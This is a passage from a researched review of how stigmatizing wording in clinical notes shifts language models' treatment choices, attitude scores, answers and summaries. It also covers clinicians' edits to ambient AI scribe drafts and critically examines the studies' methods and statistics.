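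The usual test also assumes that the answers are independent. These answers come from four stories that vary only in wording and the patient's personal details, and at temperature zero a model is likely to answer two near-copies the same way. The 4,608 answers are therefore strong evidence about how nine models handle these four stories, but much weaker evidence about how they handle patients in general.

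The rankings differ between treatment choices and attitudes:

| | Treatment choice | Attitude (PASS) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of wording | doubt had the largest effect, blame and maligning slightly smaller ones | blame had the largest effect, closely followed by maligning, with doubt weaker |
| Condition | fibromyalgia fell most, then obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease | sickle cell disease fell most, the other three by similar amounts |
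| Largest fall by model | Qwen and DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Smallest fall by model | GLM | Claude |

It makes sense that doubt had the most influence on treatment. In the fibromyalgia case, the laboratory and imaging results are normal, so a clinician has to rely mostly on the man's account. Writing that he "claims" his pain affects his work therefore leaves little to support his request. The man with cirrhosis, by contrast, has abnormal blood results and badly swollen legs in both versions of his note. Huang and colleagues offer the same explanation, that the models dismiss the patient's needs more easily when they have fewer objective findings to rely on.

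However, the neutral version of the fibromyalgia note is partly sympathetic. It calls the man "understandably frustrated" and says that he is eager to try a drug so that he can exercise. The gap in this case may therefore separate a kind note from a hostile one, with a truly neutral note somewhere in between. The four cases also ask for different decisions, so a 10-point drop in one isn't equivalent to a 10-point drop in another.

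The results also do not show that any one model is safe. Each condition had a different worst performer on treatment: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. A hospital that chose its model by average performance could still get the worst one for a particular group of patients. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude's attitude scores may be steadier because its developer, Anthropic, trains it to follow a written set of principles. That is a guess, since the nine models differ in many other ways and the experiment did not compare one model with and without such training. It also does not by itself explain why GLM, rather than Claude, had the most stable treatment choices.

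### When less care is a mistake

A lower treatment score means less intensive care, which isn't always worse care. MRI scans of middle-aged knees often show wear that would not change the treatment, and many doctors would delay both the scan and a surgical referral for a man who has no obvious swelling and has not yet tried the other treatments available. In a case like this, the stigmatizing note could lead a model to the better answer for a bad reason. Huang and colleagues did not establish which option was right in each case, for instance by having a panel of specialists choose without seeing the stigmatizing language.

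The cirrhosis case looks more serious. The man is weak, his legs are badly swollen, and he wants a referral for a liver transplant evaluation. In the neutral note, he "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months". In the stigmatizing note, he "claims to have remained abstinent". Whether he still drinks matters for a transplant, so a model that gives weight to "claims" could help to deny him an evaluation he needs. A scoring system that treats a missed scan and a missed transplant referral alike is a poor measure of harm.

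The shift is a fault whichever answer is right. If a model recommends different care for two notes that report the same facts, its advice depends on something other than the facts. Huang and colleagues say they kept all objective clinical details identical, but a few of their phrases change what the note reports, so some of the shift may be a response to different facts.

Another, harder objection is that the models are using a weak clue about the patient, not making an error. Unlike the model, the doctor who wrote the note met the man. The doctor may have chosen "claims" for a reason, perhaps because the story kept changing or the limp disappeared in the corridor. A reader with nothing else to go on might reasonably become a little more cautious.

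The objection would be stronger if doctors used doubting words only when they had reason to doubt the patient. The knee note gives no such reason, and a model has no way to find out whether there was one. Beach and colleagues also found that notes about Black patients contain more language that undermines credibility, even after adjustment for other recorded differences. If some of that gap reflects prejudice, a model that treats "claims" as evidence about the patient's pain is partly responding to how doctors see Black patients. A careful clinician would look for the reason behind the doubt before cutting back on care, but the models had only the note, four options and almost no room to reason.

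That last limitation probably made the shift larger. When Huang and colleagues had the most affected models reason step by step before choosing, the shift shrank but did not disappear. The main results therefore apply best to quick, inexpensive uses, such as a tool that suggests an order as soon as a doctor opens a record. It is not known how newer models with full reasoning would handle the same cases.

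### What the attitude scores measure

Huang and colleagues emphasize that treatment choices sometimes stayed the same while attitude scores always fell. They conclude that even a model that recommends fair care has a degraded "underlying computational representation of the patient".

A questionnaire records which answers a model gives when a prompt tells it to act as a clinician. To find out how the model represents the patient internally, researchers would have to examine its internal activity, which is a different kind of experiment. The scores also don't show that the model holds an attitude the way a resident does, one that might later make the resident slower to answer the patient's call.

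The contrast may simply come from how the two outcomes are measured. A questionnaire total adds up several answers, so it can fall by a point or two when the note becomes slightly harsher. A choice among four options changes only if the new wording affects the model enough to make it pick a different option. A model that strongly favors the scan and the referral could become somewhat more cautious and still choose both. The same wording could therefore lower the PASS score every time but change the treatment only in close cases.

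The content of the PASS also helps explain why blame lowered its scores the most. One item is about ignoring medical advice. If a note says a man "failed to follow through" with a program and was "non-compliant" with his knee brace, a model that rates him lower on that item is only reflecting what the note says.

The especially large fall for sickle cell disease needs similar caution. Huang and colleagues plausibly attribute it to suspicions of drug-seeking, but the PASS was made for sickle cell patients, so its items fit that case best. The two sickle cell notes also closely follow the pair that Goddu and colleagues used, including the detail of the girlfriend with her shoes on the bed. That experiment had been public for eight years by 2026, and the models' training text may well include accounts of it. If so, a model could be partly reproducing a known result, which is much less likely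 for the knee or liver cases.

Models can also look free of stigma when asked about it directly. SafetyNews describes research by Xi Wang, a doctoral student at Peking University, and colleagues, who asked models including Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what they made of stigmatizing claims, for example that people become mentally ill because they lack self-discipline. The models' answers were generally less stigmatizing than those thousands of people had given in earlier surveys. Wang points out that stigma is often less direct. A model can reject a general statement about people with an illness and still rate one patient lower after reading a hostile note about him, because it takes its judgment from the note. A hospital that tested its model only with general statements would miss this.

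### Wording compared with race and other details

Much of the earlier research on bias in medical models varied the patient's identity, for example by giving a model the same case with a Black and a White patient and comparing the answers. Huang and colleagues varied both the patient's identity and the wording, so they could compare the two influences in one experiment.

They measured effect size with Cramér's V for treatment choices and eta squared for attitudes. Cramér's V describes how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one fully determines the other). Eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. On both measures, stigmatizing language had a far larger effect than any demographic detail. The models were fairly consistent when only the patient's identity changed.

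This comparison somewhat favors wording, because one version of the note has 21 loaded phrases, while changing a patient's race may take a single word. Comparing one stigmatizing phrase with one demographic word would be a closer match. Eta squared also depends on how much else varies, so the model's percentage can't be compared directly with the one for Sheth and colleagues' medical students. The students differed in training, mood and opinions, which added variation to their scores, and wording accounted for 1.3 percent of the total variation. A model at temperature zero has no such differences, so wording will tend to account for a larger share even if it changes scores by the same number of points.

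Even so, the finding means that testing a model for racial bias by swapping the word "Black" for "White" can miss a disparity. A model could pass that test perfectly and still recommend less care for Black patients on average, because their notes more often contain stigmatizing language.

The effect on the average treatment gap between Black patients and others depends on how common stigmatizing language is in their notes. Himmelstein and colleagues found it 0.67 percentage points more often in Black patients' admission notes than in White patients'. If such language lowered a patient's score on the treatment scale by 20 points, that difference would lower the average score for Black patients by an extra 0.13 points. The figures from Sun and colleagues imply that about 11 percent of Black patients and 4 percent of other patients had a negative descriptor in their record, which would make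 the difference about 1.4 points. These differences are small because they are averaged over all patients, including those without such language in their notes. Each patient with it would lose the full 20 points.

### An earlier model that predicted deaths

Huang and colleagues changed only the text given to the models as input. The effect of wording in training text is harder to study in large commercial models, because few outsiders can retrain them, but easier in a small model built for one task. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model that predicted whether patients in intensive care would die during their stay.

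They used MIMIC-III, a database of more than 60,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, with identifying details removed. The model was a transformer, the general type of network behind today's language models, and was trained on clinical notes and whether each patient had survived. To find stigmatizing language, the researchers searched for 33 terms taken from Himmelstein and colleagues, including "abuser", "refused" and "noncompliant".

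In the first of two stages of experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed the notes it assessed. They removed words to see how the predictions changed, and found that stigmatizing terms made the predictions worse. They also added a statement of the patient's race. Stating that a patient was white barely changed the predicted probability of death, but stating that a patient was Black lowered it by 15.97 percent. This difference nearly disappeared when they removed the stigmatizing terms.

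In an intensive care unit, a prediction that underestimates a patient's risk of death could lead staff to watch that patient less closely. But a lower prediction for one group is not an error if that group died less often, so the researchers also needed to know how accurate the model was for each group.

For that they used the F1 score, which combines two questions about the model's predictions. Precision asks how many of the patients it expected to die did die. Recall asks how many of those who died it had picked out. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths, 60 of those patients die, and 60 others die whom it had expected to live. Its precision is 60 out of 100, or 0.6, and its recall is 60 out of 120, or 0.5. The F1 score is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

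F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

Simple accuracy would be misleading here because most patients survive. A model that predicted survival for everyone would usually be right but would never identify a patient in danger.

In the other stage, Liu and colleagues removed the stigmatizing terms from the training notes and retrained the model. With notes from the first 24 hours in intensive care, the gap in F1 score between Black and white patients shrank from 2.97 percent to 0.05 percent, and the model predicted deaths better overall.

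This is some of the most direct evidence that stigmatizing language in training text can affect what a model does later. However, the list of terms ignores context, so removing them took out more than stigmatizing language. It includes neutral or even favorable words, such as "adherent" and "compliant", as well as "combative", which in intensive care often describes a delirious patient and so may be a sign of severe illness. The gap of under three points is also small enough for chance to play a part, since the F1 score depends on the deaths in each group and only a minority of patients die.

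Liu and colleagues also looked at who had written the terms. They built a network linking clinicians who had treated the same patient, and found that clinicians with many links were more likely to have used stigmatizing language. Removing the terms only from these clinicians' notes worked better than removing them from everyone's, so a hospital could start with a small group of staff. But clinicians with many links have probably also written many notes, and the researchers recorded only whether a clinician had ever used such a term. Somebody who writes 1,000 notes is more likely to use "refused" at least once than somebody who writes ten, even if their attitudes are the same.

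Liu and colleagues show that stigmatizing language can affect a model through its training data. But their model predicts one outcome from old notes, which is very different from a chatbot trained on much of the internet and then trained further in how to answer. Their results therefore don't show how much of the shift in Huang and colleagues' models comes from training.

### When the patient does the writing

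Models also process text from patients, who now send messages to their doctors' offices and ask chatbots questions. Patients rarely write like doctors, and *AI Bias in Healthcare* (2025) describes how a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether this matters. The team gave patient questions to four models: GPT-4, two variants of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. They then altered the questions without changing the medical facts, for example by switching or removing the patient's gender.

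Other changes made the messages messier, to resemble the writing of patients with limited English, low literacy or anxiety about their health. According to *AI bias in health care reads the writer not the symptom* (2026), an essay on the physician site KevinMD, these changes altered the models' advice, and more of the resulting errors affected women. Human clinicians who read the same messages did not change their recommendations.

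The result doesn't necessarily mean that the models judge patients by who they seem to be, as the essay concludes. Typing errors and rambling sentences make any text harder to process, so a model could give worse advice because it misread the complaint. The uneven effect on women is evidence that confusion isn't the only cause, but it isn't conclusive. A better test would compare two equally messy messages, only one of which suggests anything about the writer's background.

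The cause may matter little to a patient, since a woman with poor English who is told to stay at home when she needs a doctor is worse off either way. The MIT results also show that a model can react to wording that doesn't doubt, blame or demean anyone, so some of the shift that Huang and colleagues measured could come from a general sensitivity to phrasing. They could have checked this with another set of notes, reworded just as heavily but without any stigma. The ranking by type is some evidence against this explanation, because doubt, blame and maligning had different effects on treatment and attitudes, which would be less likely if the model reacted to any change of wording. The consistent direction of the shift is also evidence against it, because random disturbance would raise the treatment score about as often as it lowered it.

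Training that makes models more polite won't necessarily help. KevinMD also describes research published in *Nature* on prejudice against people who write in a particular dialect. Training on human feedback had taught the models to refuse openly racist statements, but the prejudice about dialect remained. That research did not concern medical notes, but the problem is similar because people who rate a model's answers can mark down an insult but can't tell from a single polite answer that a decision has shifted.

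### Are models worse than clinicians?

Huang and colleagues write that the models' behavior closely mirrors known biases in clinicians, and they cite the sickle cell experiment. Residents and models did shift in the same direction after a stigmatizing note, choosing less intensive treatment and giving the patient lower attitude scores.

Models and people matched less well on which language had the largest effect. In the handoff study by Wesevich and colleagues, maligning lowered listeners' opinion of the patients much more than blame did, whereas blame had the largest effect on attitudes in the models. This is a reason not to assume that a model will react to a note as a resident would. It doesn't prove that models and people respond differently, because the two experiments used different patients, and people heard recordings while models read text.

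To say that models exacerbate human bias is a bigger claim, because it means that the same note shifts a model's decisions more than a clinician's. Showing this kind of amplification requires a comparison group, but no clinicians answered Huang and colleagues' cases. The sickle cell experiment cannot serve as the comparison, because a step from one dose of painkiller to the next has no fixed equivalent in scans and referrals.

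The MIT research included human readers, and the models were more easily swayed than they were. It would be a mistake to assume the same holds for stigmatizing language. Clinicians have long practice with badly written messages and may easily see past the spelling. But stigmatizing language comes from their own colleagues, in the style they were trained to trust, and the sickle cell experiment shows that it affects them.

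Comparing doctors and models directly would not be hard. Huang and colleagues have published their cases, prompts and the models' raw answers, so another team could give the same notes and the same four options to a few hundred doctors. Each doctor would have to see only one version of a case, as in 2018. The team could also ask specialists to decide beforehand, from the bare facts, which option each patient should get. It could then measure whether stigmatizing language shifts the doctors' choices or the models' choices more, and how often the shift leads to the wrong care.

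## Which words models choose in answers and summaries

Huang and colleagues had their models pick from fixed answers, which can reveal a shift in decisions but not the words a model would choose on its own. Other researchers examine text that models write freely. In answers to questions, they count terms that official guidance advises against, because there is usually no earlier text to compare the wording with. In summaries, they can look for changes from the original document.

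### Answers about alcohol and drugs

Yichen Wang and colleagues put 60 questions about alcohol and drug use to 14 language models, in the versions available in September 2024. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the test, reports in *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* that 35.4 percent of the answers contained stigmatizing language. Every model used such language, some more than others.

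*Unmasking AI Bias* (Walter, 2025) used 60 questions a patient might ask, with 20 each on alcohol use disorder, liver disease caused by alcohol, and substance use disorder. Two physicians compared every answer with guidance from two US research institutes, one for alcohol (the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism) and one for other drugs (the National Institute on Drug Abuse). A third decided when they disagreed.

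The most common problems were older terms such as "alcohol abuse" and "alcoholic cirrhosis", labels such as "addict", and "clean" or "dirty" for drug test results. These terms blame or malign people with a condition as a group. None expresses doubt about a patient's account, because the questions involved no patient. The terms vary widely in severity. "Junkie" is an insult, while "alcoholic cirrhosis" is a long-standing name for a disease. Questions about liver disease were more than twice as likely to produce flagged language as those about alcohol use disorder. A third of the answers were flagged, but not all of those were insulting. A simple word search would even flag an answer for citing the two institutes, because their names still contain outdated terms, as Mass General Brigham points out.

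Longer answers were more likely to contain stigmatizing language, as one would expect when a single term is enough to count against an answer. Walter gives a rate of about 2.5 terms per 1,000 words. If terms occurred at random at that rate, the chance of finding at least one in an answer of L words would be

1 − e^(−0.0025 × L), where e is about 2.718.

This gives 22 percent for an answer of 100 words and 63 percent for one of 400. Both figures are probably too high, because a model that writes "alcoholic cirrhosis" once is likely to write it again in the same answer. Still, two models with the same habits can get very different scores if one writes longer answers. A rate per 1,000 words would be fairer than the share of flagged answers, which partly ranks models by length.

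Wang and colleagues also gave the models instructions that listed forbidden terms and preferred alternatives. The share of flagged answers fell by 82 percent, to 6.3 percent, and it fell in all 14 models. Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88 percent reduction in likelihood, which is correct for the odds (from 0.55 to 0.07).

The result mainly shows that models will drop a word when told to. The instructions and the physicians presumably relied on much the same guidance, so the test rewarded models for avoiding words that appeared in their instructions. A model could replace every "addict" with "person with a substance use disorder" and still write that such people have only themselves to blame. If the instructions also made the answers shorter, that alone would have somewhat reduced the share of answers containing stigmatizing language.

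### What people write on the same subject

Whether 35.4 percent is high depends on how people write about the same conditions. In *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease*, two reviewers searched US hospital websites for "alcoholism", "alcoholic" and "alcohol abuse". At least one of these terms appeared on the websites of 72 of the 82 liver transplant centers that described alcohol-related conditions (88 percent), and on 18 of the 39 addiction psychiatry websites that described alcohol use disorder (46 percent). These percentages can't be compared directly with the models' 35.4 percent because a website contains far more text than a chatbot's answer. But they show that the older terms are still normal among liver specialists, and the models also used them most when writing about liver disease.

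Many clinicians consider these words acceptable. *Effect of Exposure to Visual Campaigns and Narrative Vignettes on Addiction Stigma* reports a trial in which some health professionals saw a campaign for better wording. In the control group, which did not see it, 81 percent agreed that "substance abuse" was appropriate in a clinical setting, and 46 percent said the same of "addict".

Comparisons between people and models are fairer when both answer the same questions. Cleveland Clinic's *When More Isn't Better* (2026) compares answers to 50 frequently asked questions about opioid use disorder from US health agencies, academic medical centers and professional societies. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT and set its reply against the organization's own answer. They used software and then human review to count terms that the National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against. The rate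 was 9.6 percent for ChatGPT and 6.0 percent for the organizations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

Cleveland Clinic presents these percentages as shares of responses, but 9.6 percent of 50 responses is 4.8, which is impossible if each question got one reply. They are more likely average shares of sentences within a response. In that case, they can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 35.4 percent, which is a share of whole answers.

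ChatGPT's answers averaged 18 sentences and the health organizations' averaged nine, so a typical ChatGPT answer would have contained nearly two flagged sentences and a typical official answer about half a sentence. Someone who read ChatGPT's whole answer would therefore see roughly three times as many, even if ChatGPT is hardly worse sentence for sentence. This study gives no good evidence that a model's vocabulary is more stigmatizing than that of health organizations, but it gives some reason to think that a model that gives longer answers exposes its readers to more stigmatizing language.

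### When the question already contains the label

*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) reports that the models in Wang and colleagues' test used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the user's question did. The 35.4 percent figure may therefore combine words the models chose unprompted with words they repeated from the user. Researchers could separate the two by asking every question twice, once with the label and once without. The rate without the label would be the model's default, and the increase with it would be the effect of mirroring.

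De Vries and Schaub also cite Hackl, whose 2023 experiment with the free version of ChatGPT used a similar design. Hackl asked questions containing phrases that health services advise against, such as "mental patients", with seven to ten questions per phrase and a new chat for each. Hackl then measured the share of mentions in the answers that put the person first, as in "people with epilepsy".

ChatGPT's wording varied widely between conditions. For cancer, it always repeated the question's term, whether that was "cancer patients" or "patients with cancer". When the question used "schizophrenic patients" or "mental patients", it nearly always switched to person-first wording and sometimes added that the user's term was outdated. For addiction and obesity, only about 30 percent of mentions put the person first. One plausible reason is that training had covered the terms most people recognize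 as offensive but not those still in everyday use.

De Vries and Schaub describe this as a contrast between addiction and conditions such as depression and anxiety, and add that models sometimes introduce stigmatizing terms about addiction unprompted. Both claims go further than the experiment supports. The mental health phrases in its reported results mostly concern schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and intellectual disability, and the questions about addiction already contained the loaded phrase, so they could not show what ChatGPT would write without it. The experiment is also small, and the model is several generations old.

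People and language models both pick up the phrasing of whoever they are talking to, including words that aren't loaded. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compares how closely humans and models match a conversation partner's use of pronouns, articles, quantifiers and other grammatical words in radio interviews. Base versions of Llama 3, which have only learned to continue text, matched their partner more closely than the human speakers did on several types of word. Small versions trained to follow instructions were closer to the human level on most of them. Pronouns carry no stigma, but a general tendency to match makes it less surprising that a model writes "addict" to someone who has just used the word.

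Whether a chatbot should replace a user's stigmatizing word depends on whom the word describes. A woman who writes "I'm an alcoholic, nine years sober" may have chosen the word deliberately, as many members of Alcoholics Anonymous do, and a chatbot would be presumptuous to correct her. The case for changing the word is much stronger when a clinic manager requests a leaflet for "alcoholics", because the manager is choosing a word for other people. People who have lived with addiction have themselves long campaigned for humanizing language, as *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance* (Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues, 2025) notes, though their campaign for better terms in public writing doesn't establish what any one person wants to be called.

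A model can often avoid the choice by writing "you". If it repeats the woman's own word, this is counted the same under fixed guidance as putting "alcoholics" in the leaflet. Wang and colleagues recognize part of the problem and want patients and relatives to help refine the definitions and lists of terms.

Careful wording by the user doesn't always prevent stigmatizing images. Heley, Hom and Laestadius (2026), in *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery*, asked ChatGPT for images of "an addict", "a person with a substance use disorder" and similar subjects. Both kinds of phrase produced somber images, including people in chains or injecting drugs in public. Of 42 images, 25 had at least one feature that guides to respectful imagery advise against, such as a dark setting or visible drugs. When the researchers gave ChatGPT five such guides and repeated the requests, only one of 42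 images had such a feature.

As a side effect of the guides, 74 percent of the new images featured Black women, whereas most of the originals featured White men. Nobody had asked for this change. Pictures are an extreme case, because an image generator has to give the person a face and a setting, which a sentence can leave out. But a written answer could also stigmatize people, even if it used person-first terms throughout, by telling a story of squalor and ruin.

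Models can also adapt to a reader's opinions. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines plain-language summaries of medical research that a model tailors to each reader, using a profile or the reader's earlier questions. The 50 participants understood summaries based on their own questions better than expert-written ones, but the researchers also found that personalization could increase the risk of reinforcing readers' biases. They did not test for stigma, but if the effect extends to it, a reader who already believes that people with addiction lack willpower might get a summary that favors that view, even if nothing in the request sounds hostile.

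### What changes between a text and its summary

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 media interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86 percent of cases, averaged over the four models and both kinds of text. The lowest rate, 14.5 percent for Llama 3, and the highest, 34.5 percent for Phi-3-mini, were both on reviews. All four summarizing models were small or already old by 2025.

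For interviews, every model turned negative originals into neutral summaries more often than it turned neutral originals into negative ones. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 11.2 and 8.6 percent of all interviews. Whether this reflects a slight tendency to soften language depends on how many originals were negative to begin with. If 70 percent were negative and 20 percent neutral, for instance, the model would have summarized about one in six negative interviews as neutral and more than two in five neutral ones as negative.

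The labels are uncertain too. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled one text in twenty, independently for originals and summaries, nearly one pair in ten would appear to change tone even if no summary did. A change of tone is also a poor guide to stigma in a medical note, because adding "claims" to a sentence would probably not change its label.

Alessa and colleagues' other measure may be more relevant to medical notes. They split each original into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. On average, summaries were closest to the beginning, and in about 6 percent of cases they represented the beginning clearly better than the middle. A doctor's note on a new patient usually begins with the patient's own account, where verbs such as "claims" and "insists" tend to appear. The examination and test results come later. A summary that favors the beginning could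 therefore keep a larger share of the wording that casts doubt on the patient than of the findings that might dispel that doubt.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) looked for framing, defined as wording or selection that steers the reader toward one interpretation. In one example, a human-written summary of a BBC article says that shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary says that a "growing scandal" has hit the country. Both may fit the facts, but the second adds a judgment.

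The researchers had three GPT models vote on whether each of 15,499 summaries contained framing. Experts then labelled a sample of 320, to show how often the vote was right. The experts found framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the models had flagged and in 16.3 percent of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rate for each system:

corrected rate = 0.778 × share flagged + 0.163 × share not flagged

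If the models flagged 30 percent of a system's summaries, for example, the corrected rate would be 0.778 × 0.3 + 0.163 × 0.7, or about 35 percent. On this measure, 31 percent of human-written summaries of health and science articles contained framing, and the rate was higher for many of the larger models. Longer summaries contained framing slightly more often, but length explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

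The comparison has weaknesses, though. The experts checked only summaries written by models, so the correction may not suit those written by people. The researchers also compared the models' summaries with human ones rather than with the articles. A framed summary could therefore reflect a framed article, and the results don't show how often a model adds a judgment that the article lacked. Still, they suggest that large models don't automatically write more neutrally than journalists, even about health.

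### Care records that differ only in gender

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used texts much closer to medical notes, descriptions of older people's needs written by social workers in a London borough between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made male and female versions of 617 of these descriptions and had four models summarize each version at six lengths. Two models, BART and T5, date from 2019, and the other two, Llama 3 and Gemma, from 2024. The versions differed only in gender, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the models.

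Some pairs of summaries differ sharply. From one record, T5 wrote that Mr. Smith is "reluctant" to accept a cream for a rash. From the matching record, it wrote that Mrs. Smith "occasionally refuses care" and is "verbally and physically abusive". From another pair, BART added a sentence for the woman only, saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The models probably didn't invent these remarks. A check for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones in all the summaries, so differences in diagnoses came mostly from what the models left out. If that also explains the remarks about the Smiths, the record described both the rash and the abuse, and T5 included one for the man and the other for the woman. Such omissions can make a summary harsher than its source even when the model adds no new accusations.

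These pairs are not typical, because Rickman chose them for their large differences in tone. The totals point the other way, if anywhere. Rickman counted words from a list of "subjective language", such as "dirty", "excessive" and "rude":

| Model | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,323 | 6,684 |
| T5 | 6,232 | 6,470 |
| Llama 3 | 14,958 | 14,767 |
| Gemma | 22,143 | 22,153 |

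Only BART's gender difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it used more of these words about men. Gemma's summaries differed by gender in other ways. They described men as "disabled" or "unable" to do things, but wrote that women "require assistance" or manage well "despite" their limitations. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the same record for a woman referred to "subsequent health complications".

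Gemma's wording is gentler for women than for men and probably contains fewer stigmatizing terms, but it is less useful to a care manager deciding how much help someone needs. Rickman worries that women could receive less care as a result, although the study did not follow any care decisions.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. But Rickman had also used Llama 3 to tidy the records, swap the genders and help compile the word lists, so the records may have suited it better than the other models. This makes its result a little less convincing.

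Rickman's problems with automatic ratings of tone are a reason for caution about studies like that of Alessa and colleagues. One of three rating tools gave different scores to records that were identical except for gender, so Rickman dropped it. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one tool rated longer summaries as more positive while the other rated them as more negative. Counting words has limits too, but readers can see which words produced the result.

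### Summaries of summaries

Hospitals that routinely use models may soon have them summarizing text that other models wrote. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories in a chain, each time working from the previous version. Negative details and those that fitted gender stereotypes survived better than others, as they had when people retold the same material. The experiment is mainly of historical interest because it used an early model and stories unrelated to patients, but the mechanism is still worth working through with invented numbers.

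Suppose each summary in a chain keeps 80 percent of the stigmatizing remarks and 60 percent of the neutral details in its source, and adds nothing. After three rounds, 51 percent of the remarks (0.8³) but only 22 percent of the details (0.6³) would remain. If the original had one remark for every ten details, the third summary would have one for about every four. Each summary would contain fewer stigmatizing remarks than its source and wouldn't look much worse, but the remarks would make up a growing share of the text.

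### The missing test on clinical notes

No published study appears to have given a model real clinical notes to summarize and counted the stigmatizing terms in the notes and in the summaries. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* tests whether a model can find stigmatizing language in real intensive care notes, but not what it writes in a summary. A model that can identify "noncompliant" as stigmatizing when asked might still copy the word into a summary if the prompt doesn't mention stigmatizing language.

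The existing tests are a poor substitute for tests on clinical notes. News articles and product reviews are written for the public, whereas clinical notes are full of abbreviations and routine phrases like "denies chest pain". Rickman's records are closer but come from social care, and Rickman compared men with women rather than records with summaries. In a clinic, the hospital's software usually supplies the prompt, which could include instructions like those that worked well for Wang and colleagues, or a template that still contains "substance abuse". A clinician may also edit the text before anyone else reads it.

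Tests of answers have concentrated on names for people and conditions, such as "addict" and "alcoholic cirrhosis", because official guidance lists them and offers replacements. But much of the stigmatizing language in notes is in verbs and punctuation. A summarizer could follow a list that replaces "addict" with "person with a substance use disorder" and still write that a person with a substance use disorder "claims" to be in pain.

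## AI drafts of clinical notes and clinicians' edits

When a clinician uses an ambient scribe, there are two versions of the text, the software's draft and the one the clinician signs. The University of California, Irvine, has piloted two commercial scribes in its outpatient clinics since late 2023. In 2026, a team there compared 66,297 pairs of draft and signed text. This evidence is much closer to real care than evidence from questions put to a chatbot.

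Each pair is one section of a note. Clinicians can have the scribe draft up to four sections: the history of present illness (what the patient says about the problem), the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan (what the clinician thinks is wrong and intends to do). The team looked for stigmatizing language using a lexicon, a fixed list of 251 terms that software counts wherever they occur. At least one term appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the signed sections.

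| | Listed term in signed section | No listed term in signed section |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed term in draft** | 11,836 | 2,371 |
| **No listed term in draft** | 4,074 | 48,016 |

In nine out of ten pairs, editing did not change whether a section contained a listed term. Among the rest, more sections gained their first listed term than lost their last one, partly because far more drafts had none. Clinicians added 7,253 mentions and removed 4,014, raising the total from 19,877 to 23,116. The team concludes that editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language. That is a fair reading of the table, but about seven in ten of the mentions in the signed sections were already in the drafts.

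Nearly all the additions were in the history (3,656) and the assessment and plan (3,504), compared with 16 in the physical exam and 77 in the results. The team points out that clinicians do most of their interpreting and labelling in the first two sections. Clinicians also used the scribe mostly for those sections. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sampled 314 edited sections from the same health system, and only 30 were exams or results. That is still about 10 percent of the sections, compared with 1 percent of the additions, so how often clinicians used the scribe for each section doesn't fully explain the difference.

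Longer notes probably don't explain the rise. A companion analysis of 62,811 section pairs, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians deleted more sentences (216,199) than they added (165,939).

### Harmless words on the list

"Control" and "believes" make up about half of all mentions of listed words in the drafts. Doctors routinely write about whether blood pressure is under control, and "believes" is an ordinary way to report what a patient thinks. Excluding these two words, the count rises from about 9,500 mentions in the drafts to about 13,500 in the signed sections.

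Without "control" and "believes", the rise is about 42 percent, compared with 16 percent for the full list. It is larger because clinicians deleted those two words more often than they added them. The two words must account for roughly half of all 4,014 removals, so much of what looks like clinicians removing stigmatizing language from the AI drafts was the removal of harmless words. For the other 249 terms, additions outnumbered removals by about three to one.

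"States" is nearly as weak a sign of stigma, although Wilfand and Grubbs object to a patient "stating he has 10/10 pain". Clinicians added it 1,176 times. Leaving it out along with the other two words would lower the rise by at most that number, so at least 2,800 extra mentions would remain, or about 30 percent more than in the drafts.

Without "control" and "believes", the share of drafts containing flagged terms falls from 21.4 percent to at most 14 percent, because the remaining 9,500 mentions could appear in no more than 9,500 drafts. Many of the other terms that clinicians added also have innocent uses. The examples in this table are invented.

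| Terms added | Times | A harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| states | 1,176 | "states the pain began on Monday" |
| control, uncontrolled | 1,164 | "asthma under good control" |
| declined, declines | 887 | "declined a flu shot" |
| apparently | 853 | "apparently had a scan elsewhere, no report yet" |
| failure, failed, fails | 703 | "heart failure" |
| believes | 481 | "believes the rash followed a new soap" |
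| unsure | 252 | "unsure of the dose" |

These rows cover three quarters of all additions. "Declined" is the oddest entry, because a careful writer would choose it over "refused". When a clinician replaces "refused" with "declined", the method counts one listed term removed and another added, so the note scores no better than before.

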